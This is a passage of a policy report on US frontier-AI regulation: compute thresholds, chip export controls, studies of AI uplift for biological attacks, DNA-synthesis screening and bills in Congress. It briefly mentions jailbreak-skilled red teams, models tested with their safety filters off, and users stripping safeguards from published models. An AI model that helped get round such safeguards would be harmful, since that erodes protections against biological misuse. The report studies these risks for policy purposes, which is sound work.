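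The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how quickly this could happen. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, competed with leading American models. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold. DeepSeek said the final training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments and staff.

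If an American company had trained the same model on the same 2,048 chips, it would not have met the thresholds of June, September or the executive order. Matheny's April proposal would have covered it on two counts, because the model had more than 100 billion parameters and the cluster had more than 1,000 chips. But the proposal would also have produced a great many useless reports, since even OpenAI's GPT-3, already three years old by then, had 175 billion parameters.

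### Computation after training

A training threshold also does not count the computing power used to run a model after training. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and generally does better the longer it works. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model with 100 billion parameters made a million attempts at a hard problem, at 10,000 tokens each, it would use about 2 × 10^21 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of 10^26. Even Alstott's customer checks would not have detected this, since he aimed them at computations large enough to be a training run.

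Developers have also shifted effort to the later stages of training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because the later stages would grow until they needed larger clusters. A law could partly address the problem by counting the computation used in every stage of training, but it would still have to exclude ordinary use.

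In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, its reasoning model. It used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models that other companies had published, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. Even if every example had been 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have taken only about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the threshold.

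Distillation of this kind is easiest when developers publish their models. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it published in July 2024. This was well under half of the American threshold, though above the European one. Anyone could then adapt the model using far fewer operations than either threshold.

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to consult the public and recommend a policy on published models. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation" and the risk that users would remove a model's safeguards. In July 2024, the department advised monitoring the risks but not restricting publication for the time being.

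These objections weaken some uses of a threshold more than others. A threshold cannot contain an ability for long once it exists, but if new abilities come from the largest training runs, the government can still use one to identify where they are likely to appear first. Suppose a new ability appeared at 10^26 operations. If the computation needed to reproduce it halved every eight months, it would fall to a hundredth of that amount in nearly four and a half years, which is roughly how long the hardware alone would keep the ability out of most people's hands. At the ends of the estimated range of halving times, the wait would be a little under three years or nearly eight.

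Experience with reasoning models suggests that the real lag can be far shorter. DeepSeek published R1 only about four months after OpenAI first released o1, with similar results on many tests. The advance came more from a new training method than from greater computing power, so a rival that worked out the method did not have to wait for computing to get cheaper. A compute threshold gives useful warning of progress that depends on more hardware, but little warning of progress that comes from new methods.

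### Witnesses who wanted to spread computing power

The company leaders who asked for licences mostly accepted regulating compute. Altman thought compute was the easiest threshold, though he preferred one based on abilities. Dario Amodei wanted to secure the supply of chips, and Brad Smith wanted licences for data centres. Other witnesses thought the problem was that too few people had computing power.

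Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist, told the House committee that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on the investor's computers. He feared a concentration like that of Standard Oil and asked Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers access to computing power and data. Lofgren asked whether a public system could still catch up, and Farshchi thought it could. He said the large companies had first built their data centres for internal needs, and a system designed only for training language models could be more efficient.

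His complaint points to a problem with customer checks. Under RAND's plan, a start-up that wanted to train a large model would have to prove its identity to its cloud provider and justify its purpose. If the provider was Microsoft or Google, the start-up would be explaining its plans to a competitor. A law could forbid the provider from using the information for anything else, but neither Matheny nor Alstott mentioned this. A public cluster would avoid the conflict because the government would already know who was using it.

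Clement Delangue of Hugging Face doubted that the largest models were the future. He expected companies to prefer small, specialised ones, because a bank's chatbot does not need to "tell you about the meaning of life", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He also cited research by CSET, Dewey Murdick's centre, to argue that researchers needed good data and access to AI systems as much as computing power. If he was right about small models, a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt nearly all commercial AI. RAND would have considered that a success, but the threshold would not help someone wrongly denied a loan by a small model.

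Rumman Chowdhury said that building a strong AI industry "isn't just about processors and microchips" and that the real competitive advantage was trustworthiness. Her proposals for outside testing had no compute threshold, because the harms she described depended on where people used a system rather than how much compute went into training it.

### Export controls on chips

Reporting rules based on computing power would show the American government what American companies were doing, while export controls are meant to keep the hardware from China altogether.

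Allen explained to the commission how the October 2022 export controls were meant to work together. The US government blocked the sale of the best AI chips to China. To stop Chinese firms from making their own, it also blocked sales of the software for designing such chips, the machines for manufacturing them, and the components for building those machines. Finally, it planned to persuade allies not to sell these products to China either.

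He thought software made the American position stronger than the chips alone would. AI researchers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's system for running many calculations at once. Anyone who gives up Nvidia's chips has to solve many hard problems that CUDA already handles. China could in time design a chip of similar speed, but its programmers would still have reasons to prefer the American one.

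Allied participation was essential because the United States does not make everything itself. Maggie Hassan pointed out in September 2023 that the controls on chipmaking machines would have been far less effective without Dutch and Japanese controls. Allen agreed, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, telling her that the United States alone produced more than half of the world's output after the Second World War but no longer did. Murdick had said in June that export controls would have to be joint to be effective.

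Allen worried most about enforcement. He told the commission that making a sale illegal is very different from preventing it, "as every street corner narcotics dealer knows". Former officials had told his team that the Russian or Chinese military could sometimes set up a shell company to buy American technology within days. The government might take years to expose the company, if it ever did, and by then the buyer would have had most of the use of the chips.

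The rules have changed repeatedly since he testified. In 2022, the government had restricted chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which it could legally sell to China because it calculated as fast as Nvidia's best product but exchanged data more slowly. The government closed that gap in October 2023. The gap had mattered, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and its engineers found ways to work around the slower connections. In December 2024, the government added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

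In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It also required licences to export unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would have put RAND's threshold into export law. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Trump's policy then moved towards allowing chip sales to China. In April 2025, his administration began to require a licence for the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. In December, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026, the Commerce Department changed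 its rules to consider such sales case by case.

The H200 performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, like the chip in the arithmetic above. A Chinese company that obtained 10,000 of them could therefore train a model with 10^26 operations in about 290 days, which the original controls were mainly meant to prevent.

Matheny had also suggested licensing some sales, but only of chips that the United States could slow down remotely. The 2026 licences set conditions on quantity, testing before export and the buyer's own checks, but they do not require this remote control, so the government has to rely on what the buyer promised when it applied. Bills in Congress would require chips to report their location, which would help to find smuggled chips but would not show what anyone was computing on them.

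Controls on shipping chips also do not stop a foreign company from renting them. A developer in China can pay for time on a cluster in another country without importing anything. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify such customers and report their largest training runs.

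## Did AI already make biological attacks easier?

RAND's case for controlling the largest models, and the chips used to train them, relied heavily on the danger of a man-made pandemic. On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott told Maggie Hassan's Senate subcommittee that AI could already help someone cause one. Dewey Murdick of CSET, who testified next, doubted that this risk should be the priority. RAND had begun an experiment to test whether AI could provide such help but had not finished it.

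### Alstott's claim and Murdick's reply

In his written statement, Alstott called existing models "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks", from the first idea to execution. He expected each generation of models to make such attacks even easier, until one person acting alone could kill millions. Machines that make DNA were also becoming cheaper and more reliable, so more people could obtain them.

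Murdick cited chatbots as a technology that might prove less transformative than people thought. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he told the senators that "the information barrier is already extremely low" and that screening DNA orders and better managing the country's genomic data probably deserved priority.

Both men could have been right. A model that saves an attacker an afternoon of reading does help him, but not by much. "Uplift", the researchers' term for how much more he can do with a model than with a search engine and textbooks, is what matters for policy. Alstott gave no figure for it. He mentioned "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving biological weapons, but the details were classified, so outsiders could not tell whether a lack of information had stopped anyone.

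Murdick's argument also doesn't explain why biological attacks are so rare if the information is so easy to get. Gregory Allen reminded the senators of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried several times in the 1990s to make biological weapons. Its attempts failed even though some members had scientific training and ties to respected research institutions. Attacks may be rare because very few people want to attempt them, or because they require practical skill that is hard to get from a book. A chatbot that answers questions while somebody works might help more with that skill than a book does, so AI could matter even if Murdick was right about information.

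Both men wanted to screen DNA orders, but they disagreed more about the rest of Alstott's plan. An assessor with the power to hold back a model is much harder to justify if the model adds little to what is already on the internet.

Allen said that biosecurity rules mostly restrict access to pathogens on a list, such as anthrax, and that an AI system might help somebody develop one that is on no list. Companies that make DNA would then have to recognise a danger that nobody had created or tested. Allen called research on how to do this some of the most promising that the government could fund.

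### What RAND's experiment found

Alstott had described a contest to see how quickly teams with and without AI could design a weapon. In the published study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest instead gave every team the same amount of time and compared the quality of their plans.

Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had a different chatbot as well. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Four biologists then scored the written plans on the science, and four security specialists scored them on the operation, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The study combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which pulls the result towards the lower score, because a plan needs both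 parts to work.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with chatbots 3.30. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 64 of 100 such experiments (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The study compared four teams with eight, so it could detect only a large effect. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the study could not rule out modest help. But its results make it unlikely that the chatbots of summer 2023 turned bad plans into workable ones, because even a 0.8-point gain would have brought the average plan to only about 4.3, which still means several flaws on the study's scale.

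Differences between the teams could also have hidden an effect. Mouton and colleagues ran three extra teams outside the main comparison. One, made up of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, earned the highest score of all 15 teams, mainly by reading published research. However, fewer experts judged its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. The other two extra teams had no real experience of biology or chatbots and came last and third from last, despite having a chatbot.

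One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects the developer's safeguards. But RAND's witnesses worried most about stolen or published models, whose safeguards a user can remove. The teams also only wrote plans. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that RAND may have overstated its result by concluding that language models did not increase the risk of an attack.

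Alstott had told the Senate as a fact that models could already help with biological attacks. Four months later, a study by his own institution did not find such help, though this did not refute him.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Better evidence came in February 2026 from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

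The participants attempted standard laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent).

The tasks were much harder than anybody had predicted. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI.

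Small gains can matter when a project has several stages. If three stages each have a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 6.4 per cent, close to what the trial found. If AI raised each chance to 50 per cent, the total would nearly double to 12.5 per cent. In a group of 77, that would mean about ten successes instead of five, a difference that a trial of this size would usually fail to detect.

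The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so someone who completed its tasks would still be far from making a weapon. It provides little evidence about trained scientists, who know better what to ask. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial can't settle what the models of late 2026 can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for it. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and say the funders had no authority over the design, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of industry influence.

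### Why the tests disagree

AI looks far more dangerous on written tests. By June 2026, models were outscoring virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Writing for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, a more worrying conclusion than that of RAND's 2024 study. They wanted better tests but feared that tests alone might not prevent a catastrophe.

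Developers were more cautious in their system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on written plans as people who had only the internet. It released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help a novice. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. Both companies acted under uncertainty, which is reasonable when the possible harm is so large, but their precautions are not evidence that AI had already made biological attacks easier.

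These results can all be correct, because each kind of test leaves out a different part of the work. Experts write the questions for a knowledge test and use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know which question to ask or notice a wrong answer. A test of plans shows whether somebody can turn answers into a convincing document, but a plan can contain mistakes that appear only when somebody tries to follow it. Laboratory work also requires practised manual and visual skills. Participants in both groups of the 2025 trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it.

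The participants' lack of manual skill was only part of the explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Better models could make fewer of those errors, but users would still have to practise the techniques themselves. If wrong answers held people back in 2025, a trial with newer models might have a different result, but nobody appears to have published one.

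Murdick had the stronger argument in 2023, when nobody had shown that AI gave attackers more than the internet did. But the 2025 trial weakens his view that the information barrier was already low, because fewer than one in fourteen people who could search the whole internet could complete the core tasks. Alstott was probably right about the direction of change but wrong to speak as though it had already happened. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on biological weapons in June 2026, they still described the erosion of the knowledge barriers as a future risk, "a real possibility".

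### Checks on people who buy DNA

Alstott's last two recommendations, customer checks and the screening of DNA orders, avoid most of this uncertainty because they don't require officials to judge what a particular model can do. Both apply at the point where a design becomes a physical substance, so they can stop people there even if AI is giving many more of them dangerous designs. If the designs were always easy to find, as Murdick thought, the checks were already overdue.

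A supplier first compares the sequence a customer orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match does not prove bad intent, since vaccine developers also need parts of dangerous viruses. The supplier therefore checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Checking the customer also gives some protection against the unlisted pathogens Allen mentioned, because a buyer can look suspicious even when the sequence does not.

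Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads one of them, asks Congress for compulsory rules. He explains that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. He also warns that matching sequences against databases will become less reliable as AI helps scientists design ones unlike anything in nature. Allen told the senators something similar.

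### The federal rules in 2026

The government had issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, long before Alstott testified, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to a framework that the White House released in April 2024. It required laboratories with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, but the requirement was not due to start until about a year later.

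In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the White House science office because he could not tell whether a new version existed. Suppliers were also uncertain. From 13 October 2026, they were supposed to catch sequences with dangerous functions, not only those that resembled something on a government list. Allen had called for this change, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before the deadline.

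The White House finally issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy as much stronger than the old framework in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA strand. NIST will test the screening software and try to evade it. New machines must not run any job that approved software has not cleared, except for limited offline use under set conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to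 five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Alstott had also suggested a threshold of about 50 units and had included the machines. The match is fairly close, but it is weak evidence of his influence because specialists had been working on screening for more than a decade.

The policy's largest gap is that it covers only people who take federal research money, which a terrorist does not need. It affects other buyers only if suppliers choose to screen everyone, and NTI points out that nothing obliges them to. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarised the views that three American specialists gave to the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of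 Johns Hopkins noted that it does not cover machines already in use, and that pathogens can be altered without starting from synthetic DNA. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics.

American rules also do not bind suppliers abroad. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes adding screening to the two governments' talks on AI. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects some foreign companies to adopt American standards without a treaty so they can keep selling to American customers. That incentive would be stronger if the rules covered every American buyer, as bills now before Congress propose.

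## What Congress and the states enacted

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring a company to obtain a licence, pass an independent test or file a report before it trained or released a frontier model. Its AI laws mainly covered the government's own use of AI. Most of the federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release came in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, as Kraus pointed out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). Duties on frontier developers came from the states, starting with California.

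Two Senate bills came closest to what the think-tank witnesses had wanted. Mitt Romney's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have let an official forbid the release of a dangerous model. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would make developers submit their models for testing. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026.

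The table grades the evidence that testimony influenced each measure. The evidence is strong if the measure's text cites the hearing or someone has reported on the drafting, moderate if the text repeats an unusual element of the testimony, and weak if many other people were proposing the same thing.

| Recommendation | Witness and date (2023) | Bill or statute | Outcome by December 2026 | Evidence of influence |
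|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, or power to block a model | Matheny, 19 April; Allen and Alstott, 19 September | S. 5616, section 5(e) | Lapsed in January 2025 | Strong: the bill cites the September hearing |
| Independent assessment | Matheny, 22 June; Alstott, 19 September | S. 5616, sections 5(c) and 5(d); S. 2938, sections 4 and 5; H.R. 9925 | S. 5616 lapsed; the others not enacted | Moderate for S. 5616; weak for the others |
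| Training-run reporting | Matheny, 19 April and 22 June | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2; no federal statute | Order revoked in January 2025 | Strong, but only for the order |
| Chip tracking | Matheny, 8 March | Chip Security Act, S. 1705 and H.R. 3447 | Not enacted | Weak |
| Cloud customer checks | Matheny, 19 April; Allen and Alstott, 19 September | S. 5616, section 5(b)(1); Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683 | S. 5616 lapsed; H.R. 2683 passed the House only | Weak |
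| Model security | Matheny, 19 April; Alstott, 19 September | Defence act for 2026, sections 1513 and 6601 | Enacted: contract terms for Pentagon suppliers, guidance for others | Weak |
| Incident reporting | Murdick, 22 June | California SB 53; H.R. 9925; House draft of the 2027 defence bill, section 1501 | In force in California; federal bills pending | Weak |
| AI hiring and careers | Murdick, 22 June; Allen and Shanahan, 6 December | Defence act for 2026, sections 1515 and 1534 | Training enacted; little on hiring | Weak |
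| Defence adoption | Allen and Shanahan, 6 December | Defence act for 2026, sections 218, 1533 and 1534 | Enacted | Weak |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Alstott, 19 September | Securing Gene Synthesis Act, S. 2400, and later bills | Not enacted | None: the first bill came before the testimony |
| NIST funding | Matheny, 22 June | Annual spending acts | Small sums for AI testing | Weak |
| Staff and software for export enforcement | Allen, 19 September | Senate roadmap; annual spending acts | Budget rose in 2026 | Moderate for the roadmap |

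### From a licence to a test

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to test their models before release and report incidents.

Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework eleven days before Gregory Allen and Jeff Alstott asked a different Senate panel for similar controls, so their testimony can't have been its source. Jason Matheny had called for licensing in April, but to the Armed Services Committee. The framework more likely drew on Blumenthal and Hawley's own hearings, where Sam Altman had asked for a licensing agency. The two senators never introduced the licensing plan as a bill.

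Romney's effort got as far as a bill. In April 2024 he joined the Democrat Jack Reed, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes safeguards for hardware, development and release, under an agency or coordinating body that the senators had not yet chosen. Maggie Hassan, who had chaired the hearing of 19 September, joined the four as a sponsor when they introduced the bill on 19 December 2024.

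The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. The office would design an evaluation, which Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls a "take-home test", and the developer would run it and submit the results. The office would then have up to 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

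Most of Alstott's plan appears in the bill in a weaker form. He wanted an independent assessor to examine models during training and again before release, whereas the bill had developers test their own models and officials check the results. He wanted customer checks on anyone running a very large computation, but the bill required them only for foreign customers. Owners of the largest data centres would have had to report only their names and locations. The bill did make cybersecurity standards compulsory for frontier developers, as Alstott had asked.

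The bill also addressed what to measure a model against, which the 2023 hearings had left open. The office would set a "baseline risk", or what a person could do without the model, and then look for an increase. RAND's experiment on biological attacks had used the same comparison. But the bill left the office to decide how large an increase was too large.

Hassan's announcement promised a "presumption of approval". Under the bill, a developer could release its model without a licence unless the office prohibited it. The bill did not require developers to wait for the review to finish, although the Commerce Department could have written rules on timing. Without such rules, a developer could have published its model on the day it notified the office, making a prohibition three months later useless.

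The bill's second section is the best evidence that any of the 2023 hearings influenced legislation. In a list of findings, the sponsors cited the September hearing by title and wrote that it included testimony that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to the dangers of general-purpose frontier models. Alstott had said almost exactly this. The sponsors did not name him, but two of the five had led the hearing.

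The citation supports the hearing's account of the problem better than it supports any particular remedy. Romney had named several possible remedies before any witness spoke. He had also told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that, in his thinking, "the frightening side has the edge". Alstott may have given him a clearer argument for something he already wanted to do.

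The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after its introduction, and Romney retired the same day. AGORA, CSET's database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that dropped licensing. Under the bill, the Energy Department would run classified tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Alstott had suggested the department as one of four bodies that could hold the power to stop a model. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Those who refused couldn't release the model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

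This bill would require developers to take part in the tests, but a company whose model did badly would receive a report on the model's risks and could still release the model. Licensing had been the main demand of the two senators' 2023 framework. The bill would instead have the department recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including any "licensing requirements".

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 cites no hearing. Its definition of an adverse incident covers more than RAND's concerns, including a "significant erosion of civil liberties" and damage to labour markets. AGORA's entry on the bill (2025) still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. A draft from Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a similar evaluation programme.

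### The Senate roadmap and the money

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, published its roadmap in May 2024, after the nine AI Insight Forums. The group asked committees to consider legislation but included no bill in the roadmap, and it was cautious about measures that would have constrained developers. It asked committees only to work out "what circumstances would warrant" requiring tests before release. It wanted rules based on what models could do, with other measures used where tests were inadequate. This left room for a compute threshold, but the group did not recommend one.

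It includes several smaller ideas from the testimony. The hosts asked committees to look into security mechanisms built into chips, which Matheny had listed among his long-shot research projects. They also suggested a centre where companies and the government could share information about AI risks. The centre would have served part of the purpose of Alstott's safe harbour, but without legal protection for the companies. It also includes better career paths for AI specialists in the armed forces, which Allen had requested, and more immigration of skilled scientists, which Dewey Murdick had requested.

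The roadmap matches the testimony most closely on the Bureau of Industry and Security. It called for money to update the bureau's computers, buy "modern data analytics software" and hire enough staff. Allen had asked for each of these in September 2023, and he attended the ninth forum that December. Few other witnesses had discussed the bureau's software. But CSIS had been making the same case outside Congress, so senators could have heard it without reading his testimony.

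Congress kept the bureau's budget at about $191 million a year through 2025, then raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The increase nearly matches the $44.6 million that Allen had wanted, but this is probably a coincidence, because the administration had by then requested a larger increase itself.

NIST did less well. The roadmap called for funding for its AI testing and for the new AI Safety Institute. The spending act of March 2024 provided up to $10 million for the institute but cut NIST's overall budget. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that July to establish the institute in law, but the full Senate never voted on it. The roadmap's largest figure, at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny had served. Congress never passed the emergency spending the hosts had proposed to reach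 it.

Murdick's call for more skilled immigrants fared worst. Congress created no new programme for them, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire foreign specialists.

### What the defence acts require

Congress treats the annual defence bill as must-pass legislation, so members attach other measures to it. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which the president signed in December 2025. Many of these provisions create a committee or require a plan or report.

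The act for 2024 started modestly. Section 1542 required the Pentagon to develop a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in AI models, much as Rumman Chowdhury had recommended in June. Section 1545 required a study of weaknesses in military AI, and section 1543 created a prize competition for detecting and marking AI-generated media. Allen had discussed detectable traces in forged video on 19 September, but both chambers had passed their versions of the bill by the end of July 2023, so witnesses that autumn could have affected only the final negotiations.

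In the act for 2025, Congress gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a legal basis. It also required yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Neither measure imposed a duty on developers of frontier models.

The act for 2026 went further by requiring the Pentagon, in Section 1513, to write security standards for AI and put them into its contracts with companies that develop or host AI for it. In writing the standards, the Pentagon must address insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering, and weigh the drawbacks of slowing development. On 19 April 2023, Matheny had proposed that Pentagon contracts require developers to protect their models from theft. The two methods are very similar, but the Pentagon had used contracts to impose cybersecurity rules long before he spoke, so the similarity is weak evidence of his influence.

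Section 6601 offers voluntary guidance to developers with no Pentagon contract. It requires the National Security Agency to explain how to protect AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Alstott had wanted this protection to be mandatory for every model above 10^26 operations.

Other sections deal with the Pentagon's own use of AI. Section 1533 requires common standards for assessing the department's AI models, including test procedures and security. The idea matches Jack Shanahan's request for testing throughout a system's life. The standards are due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems by January 2028, a timetable that does not suit the pace of AI development. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer. Chowdhury's suggestion that licences depend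 on the number of users had a similar problem.

Section 1534 creates a task force for "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff with little technical knowledge can try AI. The sandboxes would give the armed forces some of the practice that Allen and Shanahan wanted, though the section does not change how the military promotes experts. Section 1515 adds AI to cybersecurity training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

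Section 1535 sets up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials, which loosely resembles the monitoring office Murdick proposed. The committee must forecast how advanced AI will develop, study what rivals are doing and plan for artificial general intelligence. Congress gave it no staff or money of its own. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and it disbands eleven months later. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that it had met, although the Pentagon did not have to announce a meeting.

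The intelligence provisions in the same act partly address Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey's complaint that safeguards left out the security agencies. Section 6603 requires intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI, covering fairness, transparency and lawfulness as well as performance. Congress did not give the public access to the results or create the independent overseer that Patel wanted. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which she had suggested for the job, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its Democratic members.

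It is uncertain how the Pentagon will apply the safeguards. Kraus contrasts the testing provisions with the January 2026 AI strategy, in which the department calls moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He suggests that the assessments may focus less on safety than the law's wording implies.

The bill for 2027 was unfinished at the start of December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which applied Murdick's idea only inside the Defense Department. The next section of the draft's AI provisions set out a framework for deploying models rapidly. Legal 500's *The 2026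 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that disputes over total spending and military action against Iran had made the bill's future uncertain.

### Chips, rented computers and DNA

The Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, resembles Matheny's suggestion that the government track AI hardware. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. Matheny had also raised what people used the hardware for, which the bill does not address. By 2025, reports of smuggling to China were reason enough to propose the bill, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence.

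The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department apply export controls when foreign customers rent chips over the internet instead of importing them. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Matheny and Alstott had wanted cloud companies to be required to ask every customer about large training runs, but the bill would not require this.

A third chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the 2026 defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators removed it after the White House reportedly resisted. In November 2026 members of both parties were again pressing for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

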